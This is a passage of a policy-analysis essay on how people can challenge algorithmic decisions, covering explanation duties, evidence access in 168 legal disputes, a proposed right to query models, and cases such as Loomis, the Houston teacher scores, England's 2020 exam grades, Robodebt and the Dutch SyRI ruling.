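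Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30 percent after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. The airline first answered complaints by saying the algorithm had acted on its own. Germany's competition authority cleared Lufthansa, but said the use of an algorithm had no bearing on the outcome.

Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest two rules that could have met the authority's concerns. The airline must sell all its cheaper tickets before offering more expensive ones, and the prices in each tier must stay within 30 percent of their average for the same route and day over the previous five years. If the average for a tier was €100, a fare of €128 would pass and a fare of €135 would fail. A passenger could find out whether the airline had followed the rules without understanding the software.

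The check can't help a passenger who thinks a 28 percent increase is already unfair when a competitor has just collapsed. She is challenging the 30 percent limit, and the check will only confirm that the airline stayed within it. Aler Tubella and colleagues want an organization to negotiate the rules with its own staff and, where possible, with users and regulators. Once a regulator has accepted the rules, proof that the airline followed them would be enough to dismiss a complaint. People could then challenge the values mainly during the negotiation, before most passengers have a reason to care.

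They expect the method to work best where regulations are clear and concern the system's own behaviour. A limit on ticket prices fits this description much better than a duty to treat a borrower fairly.

### Replace explanation, subordinate it or keep both

Replacing explanation with the ability to challenge makes the most sense for professionals who can question a tool as they work, though even they need information about its reasoning, as the principles from Hirsch and colleagues show. It would be a mistake for people subject to the decisions. A lender that accepted complaints but disclosed nothing about its rule would hear mostly about errors that applicants could guess. It would also fail applicants who have no complaint, such as someone who accepts being refused but wants an explanation of what income she would need.

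A second option is to treat explanation as a means to challenge, as Hildebrandt and many of the experts do. This gives a useful test of what to disclose. Schmude and colleagues similarly advise public institutions to consider which kind of challenge an explanation makes possible. But an institution that allows no challenge could then say it has no reason to explain anything, even though that may be when journalists and voters most need an explanation.

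If explanation and challenge are separate duties, a lender can't use a detailed letter explaining its decision as an excuse for having no appeals process, or its appeals process as an excuse for a vague letter. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that decision makers often have little incentive to give people evidence that could help them challenge a decision, which is a good reason not to let institutions choose which duty to fulfil.

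Explaining decisions and handling challenges to them takes more resources than doing either alone. One of the experts who spoke to Schmude and colleagues warned that an agency that did both properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". Some of the experts suggested involving citizens in the design of public systems, so that fewer people would find the results unacceptable. An institution could also reduce both duties to formalities that give only the illusion of a remedy, such as explanations that nobody understands and appeal forms that nobody reads.

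Separate duties are still the best of the three options for people subject to automated decisions, provided that explanations meant to support a challenge contain the information it requires. They don't replace the outside scrutiny that Edwards and Veale recommend, because people with both an explanation and a right to appeal may still not see harms to groups.

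## What does a person need to win a challenge to a single decision?

An applicant can have a clear explanation and a right to appeal and still lose a good case. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five points at which a challenge can fail. For example, suppose again that our loan applicant scored 0.78 instead of 0.82 because her file includes another customer's missed payment.

The lender may give her no reasons. If it tells her only that her application was unsuccessful, she doesn't know there is a missed payment to dispute. Or it may give her reasons without evidence. If it cites her "repayment history", she may suspect a mistake, but she can't see her file or find out whether correcting the mistake would get her the loan.

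Even if she gets the file, she may have evidence but no forum, because the lender's call centre can't reopen applications. An appeals desk would give her a forum, but it might have no standards. If the lender has never said what evidence would change a decision, a reviewer could accept her proof or reply that the model considers many factors, and she couldn't show that either response was wrong. Even with standards, she may have no remedy if the reviewer agrees that the payment isn't hers but nobody corrects the record or reconsiders the loan.

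The forum's standards also determine what she can argue about. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a challenge as an argument over both facts and norms. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income, and says that its limit protects people from debts they can't afford. She could reply that the bank has her debts wrong, or that fairness in lending should outweigh the limit. If our applicant did miss the payment, but was in hospital at the time, she can only argue about norms, and a reviewer who may only correct records can't consider that argument. Huang and Grote note that what counts as compelling evidence also depends on the standards of the practice or legal system.

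### 168 legal cases

Stewart thinks laws and researchers have focused on giving people reasons and neglected giving them evidence. Stewart based this on 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, most of them American, and coded each dispute by how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant the input data, the system's outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant outputs, or patterns that challengers could infer from aggregate data. A win could be a judgment, a court order, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

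| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved | Success in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |

People succeeded without access in only one case, and evidence played no part in it. California's unemployment agency had locked out large numbers of people to try to stop fraud, and it reversed course after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

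All six cases that were lost despite full access were suits against online platforms, such as *Gonzalez v. Google*. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post, although the case list also cites an anti-terrorism law for one case. Evidence helps only if the law recognizes the complaint. Our applicant could know everything about the lender's formula and still lose if no rule stops lenders from counting payments missed during a hospital stay.

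Stewart also compared cases by the quality of the explanation people received. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Among those with evidence, 92 to 94 percent won, whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. This fits the critics' view that explanations achieve little by themselves, but four cases are too few to establish it.

The table also can't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may grant access more readily in strong cases, and defendants often settle when their documents look bad. One researcher did all the coding. The rule for borderline cases was to record partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Challengers with a specific claim already have a better case, so the rule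 itself creates part of the link between access and success.

The figures for cases without access are especially unreliable. The paper's own case list contains 13 such losses, not 10. According to the notes, three of these are employment cases against Uber and Lyft that ended because of arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private process instead of a court. Those workers could not have their claims decided in court, whatever evidence they had. Many of the 168 cases are also not challenges to a single decision. One is a government action over hidden fees at the delivery company Grubhub.

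The argument for access doesn't depend on these statistics. A person who can't see her file will struggle to prove that it is wrong. Stewart argues that a challenge should fail when the evidence doesn't support it, not because the challenger couldn't get the evidence.

### A right to query the system

Stewart proposes a right to test a system with altered inputs, which resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues favour but adds an appeals procedure. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it. She could submit up to 50 altered applications and get a score, a measure of its uncertainty and a percentile rank for each. If a change that should be irrelevant made a large difference, she would have grounds for appeal and the organization would have to justify the difference. If the organization hadn't kept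 that version of the model, the presumption would be in her favour.

Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 on a hiring screen that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to explain the difference, although it doesn't prove age discrimination. People will disagree about which changes should be irrelevant. An employer might say that "25 years" of experience tells it more than "extensive" experience does, and whoever hears the appeal would have to decide whether that difference should count.

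Our applicant could delete the missed payment and see her score rise from 0.78 to 0.82. Missed payments are supposed to matter, so this alone gives her no grounds for appeal. Together with proof that the payment isn't hers, it shows that she was denied the loan because of the error. But she couldn't test whether being in hospital should make a difference, because the model has no input for it.

One objection is that people would use the queries to work out how to get a false application approved. Stewart replies that 50 queries reveal very little about a model with dozens of features. That may be so, but three well-chosen queries would reveal all three unknown numbers in the toy formula. For systems that detect fraud, where the incentive to cheat is strongest, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Organizations could cheat too, by recognizing test queries and returning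 harmless answers, so regulators would have to make unannounced checks.

Companies may also object that queries expose trade secrets. Under the proposal, people get results but no code or training data, which protects a complex model fairly well. But people could work out a two-feature formula from the results, so a lender that uses one would in effect be publishing it.

Stewart estimates the cost at a single-digit percentage of the cost of deploying a system, based partly on disputes over American credit reports. Consumers file about 8 million of these disputes a year, equivalent to 4 percent of the 200 million people who use credit, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. The comparison is doubtful because many of those 200 million people had not been refused credit, so a larger share of refused applicants might ask for access. Keeping old models running is also a different job from checking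 a record.

### Two courts and two secret scores

Two American courts have reached different results on whether a government may use a score that the person affected can't check. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed it. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation.

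Loomis argued that he couldn't verify his score because its maker, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. The court answered that he could check the inputs, since the report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The judge hadn't seen how Northpointe weighted the inputs either. The court required written warnings about the secrecy, possible racial disparities and the lack of any validation study in Wisconsin. It also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be.

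The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. This made the score almost impossible to challenge, since even proving it wrong would not have changed the sentence. Huang and Grote point out that when a human makes the final decision, the person affected also needs to know how the decision-maker used the model's output. Loomis had only the judge's own statement about that. Stewart responds to such claims that someone should explain the score if it influenced the decision, or explain why the institution uses it if it didn't.

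Stewart also writes that the court called COMPAS's opacity "a significant problem". The phrase comes from one concurring justice, Shirley Abrahamson, who was describing how little the court itself understood COMPAS. Lawyers for both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how it worked, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

A year later, Houston's teachers did better in court. Their school district used EVAAS, the software that Jacobs and Mulligan criticized for turning a vendor's idea of good teaching into policy. The district could end teachers' contracts over low scores, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores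 were correct. The vendor kept its code secret even from the district, which never checked the results. Even the teachers' expert, who had far more access than any teacher would, couldn't reproduce the scores.

The district's handling of mistakes was an extreme form of Stewart's fifth failure. The district would not promptly correct a score even when it knew of a mistake. Correcting one teacher's score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report.

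The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and had no samples left to retest. It agreed that the teachers also needed a chance to test the evidence against them. If the vendor kept its secrets, the district couldn't use the scores to dismiss people, and the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the two sides settled that October. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them.

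The teachers lost their other main argument, that the scores were a poor measure of good teaching. Education Week (2017) reported that the method put some teachers at risk of lower scores, including those with English-language learners or high-achieving students. But the constitutional test for this kind of complaint is very easy for governments to pass, and the court held that it lets them use "blunt tools". In Diakopoulos's terms, the teachers won support for a challenge to the facts but lost their challenge to the norm.

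The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Loomis could check the answers about his own record, but a teacher's score depended on the test results of students across the state, which she couldn't see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also concluded that the judge had given COMPAS little or no weight, while in Houston a teacher could lose her job over a low score. Neither ruling would help our applicant, because both apply constitutional limits on governments and her lender is private.

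### When the evidence comes from software

Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, face similar obstacles when police and prosecutors rely on AI. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* draws on interviews with 17 people who work in public defence in the United States, mostly about facial recognition and software that analyses mixed DNA samples.

Defenders often didn't know that software had played a part. Several believed that police were hiding their use of facial recognition and mentioning only that a witness had identified the suspect. Some lab reports gave results from DNA software without naming it, so a lawyer had to recognize the wording to know it had been used.

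Those who did know had trouble getting evidence. Companies claimed trade secrets. One defence team asked for records of software bugs and learned that no such records existed. Another participant said that police had to keep only the first eight of about 200 possible matches from a facial recognition search. One company's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, prevented an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's permission. Defenders could ask a lab to rerun DNA software using the defence's account of events, but some labs told prosecutors about these requests, which revealed the defence's strategy.

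Facial recognition also shows that someone can have a strong objection but nowhere to raise it. Police may put the software's suggested match in a set of photographs and show them to a witness. If the witness picks that person, the witness's identification becomes the evidence at trial. Defense lawyers can ask for a hearing on whether evidence is reliable, but most courts have refused to hold one on software that police used only to find a lead.

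Even a successful challenge may reveal little about the software. Several defenders said that when they got close to examining it properly, the prosecutor or company withdrew the evidence, or the prosecutor offered a better plea deal. They generally had to accept because their duty was to their current client, and the next defendant then had to start again.

The researchers didn't interview judges, prosecutors or software companies, and a sample of 17 people is too small to show how common these problems are. The interviewees' accounts do show that having a lawyer and a court hearing is not enough to win a challenge if the other side controls the evidence.

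### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Human review is of little use if the reviewer won't disagree with the software. One defender said judges and jurors trust a machine because it "doesn't have feelings". Others said judges assumed DNA software was as reliable as ordinary DNA testing, or were reluctant to oppose the police who used it.

A reviewer can also defer to a score because her employer expects it. Houston's school district argued that a hearing officer was free to disregard a teacher's score. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas said this "beggars belief", because the school board itself used the score to define which teachers were ineffective. Training hearing officers in statistics wouldn't have prevented this kind of deference.

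A lender's reviewer has a similar incentive. If she approves our applicant at 0.78 and the applicant defaults, she may have to explain why she overruled the model. If she upholds the refusal, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

Institutions can make it easier for staff to disagree with a score. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that staff would disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, and Northpointe's guide recommended encouraging them to override the score where appropriate. An employee who overrides one score in ten has no reason to feel she is breaking the rules. But the ruling in Loomis's case doesn't say how often staff actually disagreed.

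Diakopoulos, citing work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, says that a reviewer needs to know the reasons meant to justify an output and have the authority to act on them. Organizations may not want to give reviewers that authority. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to cut people's care services. The state defended it as "much more objective" than human assessors, until lawsuits and a public outcry led the state to abandon it. An agency that sees human judgement as the source of bias has little reason to let a person overrule its software. The same study found that organizations also blame front-line staff for a system's errors, even when they have little control over the results.

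There is little direct evidence about appeals. In the experiments that Buijsman reviewed, some people relied on AI too much and others ignored good advice, but they were making first decisions. Someone who reviews a refusal after a complaint might be more sceptical, or keener to defend a colleague.

### Who can afford to challenge a decision

The Houston teachers had expert witnesses, three years to pursue their case and a union with more than 6,100 members. Their settlement included $237,000 for legal costs. Our applicant has none of these resources, and a lawyer could easily cost her more than the loan is worth.

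Stewart found a similar gap. Government agencies obtained evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with private lawyers or no lawyer got none in 9 of 32. Those who did get evidence won all 17 of their cases outside the platform suits. Stewart's groupings by resources vary within the paper, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

A free lawyer can help only if she has time for the case. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* cites a national study in which almost three quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended limit of 400 minor cases or 150 serious ones per lawyer. In New Orleans, defenders at one time had about seven minutes for each client. Independent experts are also scarce, and in one participant's area they had to wait until the end of a case to be paid. One lawyer said in-house experts make a "night and day" difference, but most offices can't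 afford them.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for plain-language notices, simple filing, support for the people affected and impartial review within a fixed time. Stewart adds publicly funded testing services and standard tests that run automatically on request. The person would get a report that someone with an eighth-grade education could read. Stewart admits that professionals may still have to do much of the work, as they do in American housing, where trained testers have long submitted matched applications to uncover discrimination.

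All these measures depend on someone complaining. The woman in the Boston area who won her housing appeal told researchers she wouldn't appeal again, because she didn't want to bother anybody. A lender could reach people like her by checking the records behind every narrow refusal, say those between 0.75 and 0.80, and asking each applicant whether the missed payments on her file were hers.

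## How can the values of a whole system be challenged?

A lender that checks every narrow refusal will catch more errors in applicants' files, but its 0.80 threshold will still apply to everyone. People who object to the threshold have to challenge the system itself. Such challenges have ended an exam grading system in England, a welfare debt scheme in Australia and a fraud detection system in the Netherlands, with explanation playing a different part in each.

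### England's exam grades

The British government cancelled the summer exams in March 2020, and the A-level algorithm that Pamuk discusses replaced them. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had advised holding the exams with social distancing. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons Education Committee that the education secretary chose calculated grades without consulting Ofqual further (*The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). The government's instruction to keep results in line with earlier years set the system's most important value before anyone had designed a formula.

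Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked their students in every subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), these grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top A-level grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so using teachers' grades unchanged would have penalized students with strict teachers.

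Ofqual's model therefore predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in a subject. It started from the school's past results and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous years' students. The teachers' rankings then determined which students got which grade.

This example is simplified to leave out the adjustment. Suppose that in past years 10 percent of a school's history students got an A, 30 percent a B, 40 percent a C and 20 percent a D. This year the school has 20 history students, and their teacher proposes five As, seven Bs, six Cs and two Ds. The model gives the top two students an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. Nine of the 20 drop a grade. Even an excellent student can't get an A*, because nobody at the school got one in those past years.

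The same results can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on which figure is reported. Ofqual announced that 96.4 percent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reported that almost 40 percent of teachers' assessments had gone down by at least one grade. In the example, the corresponding figures are 100 percent and 45 percent.

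Ofqual published its method, but late. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), Ofqual referred schools to a film and a factsheet but withheld the "precise details" until results day. It published those details on 13 August, in a technical report that FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* lists at 319 pages. Four days later the government abandoned the model, conceding in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* that it had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) told A-level students that they would get their teacher's grade if it was higher than the model's.

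There were causes besides public anger. On Saturday 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, and the education secretary objected that evening. Ofqual's board met at about 10 p.m. By Sunday evening it had decided that the only orderly solution was to use teachers' grades.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* identifies the belief that the model had penalized poorer students as a key cause of the dissatisfaction. At grade C and above, the model had lowered results by 10.42 percentage points for students from poorer backgrounds and by 8.34 points for those from richer ones. Ofqual replied that the gaps between groups in the final grades were about the same as in earlier years. Both statements can be true if teachers had graded poorer students more generously. But Ofqual was treating the usual gap between rich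 and poor as an acceptable standard, which is a value judgement.

The other objection was that a student's grade should depend on her own work. Ofqual's chair described 1,000 students who each have an 80 percent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it in the exam. The model in effect chose the 200 without anyone sitting an exam. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias, accepts that some adjustment for a school's record was reasonable, but argues that following the record in such detail is an unfair way to measure individual achievement.

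A better explanation would not have answered that objection. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, Ofqual's chair admitted that the approach had lost public confidence even when it was "operating exactly as we had intended it to". Ofqual had an interest in blaming the task it was given, but the public also rejected the different models that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used that year. People needed to know that past results counted before they could object, but one sentence was enough to tell them.

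### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian system, mentioned earlier, that spread people's yearly income evenly across the year. The government rolled it out nationally in 2016. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system divided $26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and treated her as earning $1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before, the government demanded some of her benefits back.

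Anyone could understand this method, and people who did could sometimes get a debt cancelled, but the scheme continued. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government accepted the result in each case without appealing and kept using the method against everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people outside those cases could use Carney's reasoning.

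The scheme ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. Her entitlement depended on what she had earned each fortnight, which a yearly average could not establish. On 27 November 2019 the government consented to a court order declaring the demand invalid, because officials had no evidence that could show she owed the money. Nouws (2026) notes in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* that this ruling followed years of criticism from victims and national inquiries.

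When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it put the unlawful claims against about 433,000 people at A$1.73 billion or more. According to a royal commission's July 2023 report, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law.

Robodebt contained a disputed value, since it made people disprove debts that the government had not established. Critics objected to this early and were right, but they needed a court to act on their objection. The averaging rule could also be tested against the law, which already specified whose income counted and when. Few value judgements can be tested in this way.

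### The Dutch SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, let Dutch authorities combine personal data from many agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, property, housing, debts and benefits. Civil society organizations sued the state.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled in favour of those challenging SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud. It based the ruling on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if it strikes a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government would not disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid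 detection. The court therefore could not check how the system worked, and people could not defend themselves against it. The authorities did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. Secrecy made it impossible to tell whether they had dealt with that risk. The court held that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been much more tolerant of secrecy in Loomis's case, requiring only warnings and limits on use.

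Explanation mattered more in this case than in the other two, but the missing explanation concerned the system as a whole, not one person's risk score. The judgment also left part of the dispute over values unresolved. A government could answer much of the court's criticism by publishing its indicators and still search only poor neighbourhoods.

### Treating a purchase as a policy decision

All three challenges succeeded only after the authorities had started using the system. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, want governments to debate a system's values earlier, when they buy the software.

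Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS. After Loomis lost in Wisconsin, the federal government urged the U.S. Supreme Court not to hear his appeal, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS took account of gender. Wisconsin's courts may not use gender as a factor in sentencing. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had considered the question, and conclude that it left the matter to the vendor. Other governments also know little about their software. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs, and only Allegheny County supplied both the algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most of the others had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve.

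The rules on government purchasing explain part of this. They promote competition and good prices, and generally only a company that lost the contract can challenge a purchase. The law also exempts contracts from the notice and comment procedure that federal agencies must normally follow for new rules. An agency can therefore adopt a vendor's threshold with less scrutiny than if it wrote the same threshold into a regulation.

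Mulligan and Bamberger would require reasons, a written record and public participation for design choices that limit officials' future discretion or choose between competing goals. American courts can already overturn an agency's policy as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency's reasoning was inadequate. Suppose a benefits agency buys fraud software that flags anyone with at least a 30 percent chance of having been overpaid. Of every 100 people who score exactly 30 percent, 70 will have been paid correctly. Under the proposal, the agency would have to disclose this, compare other thresholds, take public comments and defend its choice. A court could reject a decision that ignored the 70 people, but it would not pick the threshold itself.

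Much of the record would come from an *impact assessment*, in which an agency, before using a system, sets out its likely effects and the reasons for its design. American agencies have long written such assessments for environmental effects and have written them for privacy since 2002. An assessment makes officials consider a problem but doesn't dictate what they do about it, and the quality varies. Mulligan and Bamberger contrast two departments that adopted radio-frequency identification chips. The Department of Homeland Security did so responsibly, while the State Department failed to discuss the technology, the alternatives or the risks. They conclude that agencies need experts to carry out the assessments and should publish the results. A 2019 bill in Congress on algorithmic assessments did not require publication.

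Few people can comment usefully on a formula, so Mulligan and Bamberger suggest simulations that let the public switch between measures of fairness and see what changes. Designers can also make the value choices in software adjustable. HunchLab, a program for predicting crime, lets each community decide how much more important it is to stop a murder than a burglary, though a police chief could set that weight without consulting residents.

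Some of these ideas became federal practice under President Biden. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) describes M-24-10, a White House memorandum on agencies' own use of AI. When a use of AI affected people's rights, the agency had to assess its impact, test it in real conditions, consult affected communities and monitor the results. Agencies also had to publish plain-language lists of their uses of AI, tell people about adverse decisions and provide a way to appeal to a human. They assessed each use of the software, such as helping to decide benefit claims, as well as the software itself. This matters because a risk score that does little harm when used to schedule home visits could do a great deal when used to stop payments.

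Mulligan worked on AI policy in the White House in 2023 and 2024, so this is partly an insider's account. Written requirements also don't prove that any agency changed a system after consulting people. The arrangements were easy to undo. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with a memorandum that kept some of its safeguards, including impact assessments for high-impact uses. The administration had already closed 18F, one of two central teams of technologists that Mulligan and Bamberger had hoped would help agencies judge what they were buying.

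### Keeping a system open to dispute

A decision that was reasonable at purchase can turn out badly later. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) argues that people should be able to dispute a system throughout its life, from the first plans to everyday use. It identifies five features that make this possible, based on a review of earlier research. The examples below apply them to the toy lender.

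| Feature | What the lender could do |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Run each application through a second, independent model and send disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control | Let loan officers correct a score or add facts, such as a stay in hospital |
| Explanations of the system's behaviour | Tell people the target, the formula and the threshold |
| Requests for human review | Let an applicant ask a person to reconsider |
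| Tools for outside scrutiny | Let campaign groups test the model and compare approval rates |

Most of these features help with single decisions. Outside scrutiny is the most useful to someone who objects to the threshold, because a campaign group could work out how many people a lower threshold would admit.

Alfrink and colleagues also list six practices for the organization. Five are fairly conventional: safeguards before launch, quality checks during development, checks after launch, plans to reduce risk, and oversight by third parties. The sixth is an "agonistic" approach to development, which draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's idea that conflict over values is a permanent part of democracy. Developers who adopt it invite people to argue about how the data and the model represent them, and don't expect everyone to agree.

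In *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues tried the idea with 18 practitioners. In five workshops, the participants redesigned an existing public system using a diagram that presented public AI as an arena for disputes. They produced ten designs, though they still sometimes thought of AI as a black box or a sovereign. The workshops tested whether designers can use the idea, but did not involve people changing a running system that affected them.

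The 2024 paper also recommends looking for patterns in complaints. If dozens of applicants tell the toy lender that they missed payments while in hospital, the lender has a reason to reconsider how it counts missed payments, even if it rejected each complaint under the existing rule. Robodebt's managers had this kind of evidence in the tribunal's decisions and did not act on it.

Nouws looks for the cause in how public bodies organize design work. Officials who write policy seldom think of themselves as designers, so they underestimate how much they shape the software. Meanwhile, the people who build the application take over decisions that caseworkers used to make. Nouws calls the result *algorithmic Kafka*, in which a digital bureaucracy traps people who don't know how to solve the problems it causes. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, false accusations of fraud pushed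 many parents into debt.

Nouws proposes four principles. Public bodies should create the role of a designer for the whole system, write specifications that cover people and institutions as well as technology, make room for reflection and learning, and set up checks and balances. Nouws evaluated these principles partly through a simulated design exercise. A simulation can show whether officials understand the principles, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would follow them under a deadline like Ofqual's.

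### An exchange of justifications

The French computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer offer a more formal procedure in *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021). They hold that anyone justifying or contesting a decision needs a *norm*, an independent standard of what a good decision is, and evidence that the norm applies to the case. They built a prototype and applied it to credit decisions.

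The toy lender could cite the norm that it should make only loans it expects to be profitable, and show that it loses an average of 1 on each loan to people who score 0.78. The applicant could cite the norm that a lender should also count harm to borrowers, and show that refusing people like her leaves them worse off by an average of 4.68. Both have followed the procedure and know exactly where they disagree, but they still need someone to decide which norm should prevail.

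Such a procedure is hard to put into practice because somebody has to make each norm precise enough to test, as with the compliance contracts that Aler Tubella and colleagues propose. The institution also usually holds the evidence, and it may try to decide which norms count. An exchange of justifications works best when a law or public decision has already set the norm, as Australian law did for fortnightly income.

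### Who can bring a challenge?

Courts hear cases only from people with *standing*, a stake in the dispute that the law recognizes. Dutch law lets organizations sue to protect other people's interests. This was important in the SyRI case because someone flagged by a secret system may never find out. In Australia, individuals had to sue over Robodebt, and the government could undermine a case by dropping the debt. It dropped Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued, so her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid needed another client's case, Amato's, to get a ruling.

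One objection to letting organizations sue is that nobody elected them. For example, a privacy group might oppose all data sharing between agencies, while many claimants would welcome it if it sped up their benefits. This is not a serious problem when the question is whether a system breaks the law, because the answer doesn't depend on who asks, but the objection is much stronger when the question is where to set a threshold. An elected body, or a consultation that reaches the claimants, has a better claim to decide that.

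People without standing can still use political pressure, but some groups can apply much more of it than others. England's students all got their results on the same day, during a quiet month for news. Robodebt's letters arrived separately over several years, and many recipients assumed the mistake was their own.

### When people disagree about values

A successful challenge may simply replace one group's values with another's. When the government adopted teachers' grades in England, it helped students whose teachers had been generous and did nothing for equally good students whose teachers had been strict. Ofqual's chair also argued that standardized grades were fairer to the following year's candidates. Hardly anyone was protesting on behalf of those candidates or the students with strict teachers.

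Majorities can also support harsh rules. Ministers defended Robodebt as a way to protect taxpayers' money, and a public consultation might well have endorsed it. For this reason Nouws wants public systems to satisfy the rule of law as well as democracy. Democracy gives people an equal part in making decisions, while the rule of law has to protect them from arbitrary power even when that power is popular.

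Many disagreements fall within those limits, including the one between 0.71 and 0.80. Mulligan and Bamberger would let the responsible agency decide if it answers the main objections. Alfrink and colleagues expect the argument to continue and want the system to stay open to change. An institution can do both, for example by choosing 0.75, publishing its reasons, and setting a date to review the figure based on what happened to the people just above and below it.

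### Consultation as a ritual

England's grading model went ahead after considerable consultation, despite MPs' concerns about fairness and transparency. Ofqual (2020) received 12,623 responses to its proposals. The House of Commons Education Committee set out the MPs' concerns in July in *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020). Its chair, Halfon, repeated them in *The unconscious bias of standardised grades* the day before the results.

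The warnings had so little effect partly because people were commenting on a procedure and not on its results. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that tests of public acceptability had focused on the process of calculating grades and not on the impact on individuals. A parent might accept that grades should take a school's record into account, and still be outraged to learn that her daughter can't get an A* because nobody at the school has had one before. Ofqual knew this could happen to high achievers at low-performing schools, a group that an MP put at about 0.2 percent of young people. It thought finding them reliably required human judgement, and left most of that judgement to appeals after the results.

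Mulligan and Bamberger cite a warning from the legal scholars Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman that impact assessments, too, can turn into box-ticking and make harmful conduct look legitimate. Mulligan and Bamberger themselves prefer assessments that focus on human rights and involve the people affected. Nouws is also suspicious of ethical language, and suggests that calls for AI ethics give politicians a chance to stifle political debate.

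Consultation can still broaden a debate. When the U.S. government considered restricting AI models whose parameters anyone can download, the discussion at first centred on weapons and cyberattacks. Mulligan and Bamberger report that public comments and meetings widened it to include competition and scientific research. The resulting report, in July 2024, advised against restrictions for the time being. Nobody can say whether officials would have reached the same conclusion without the comments.

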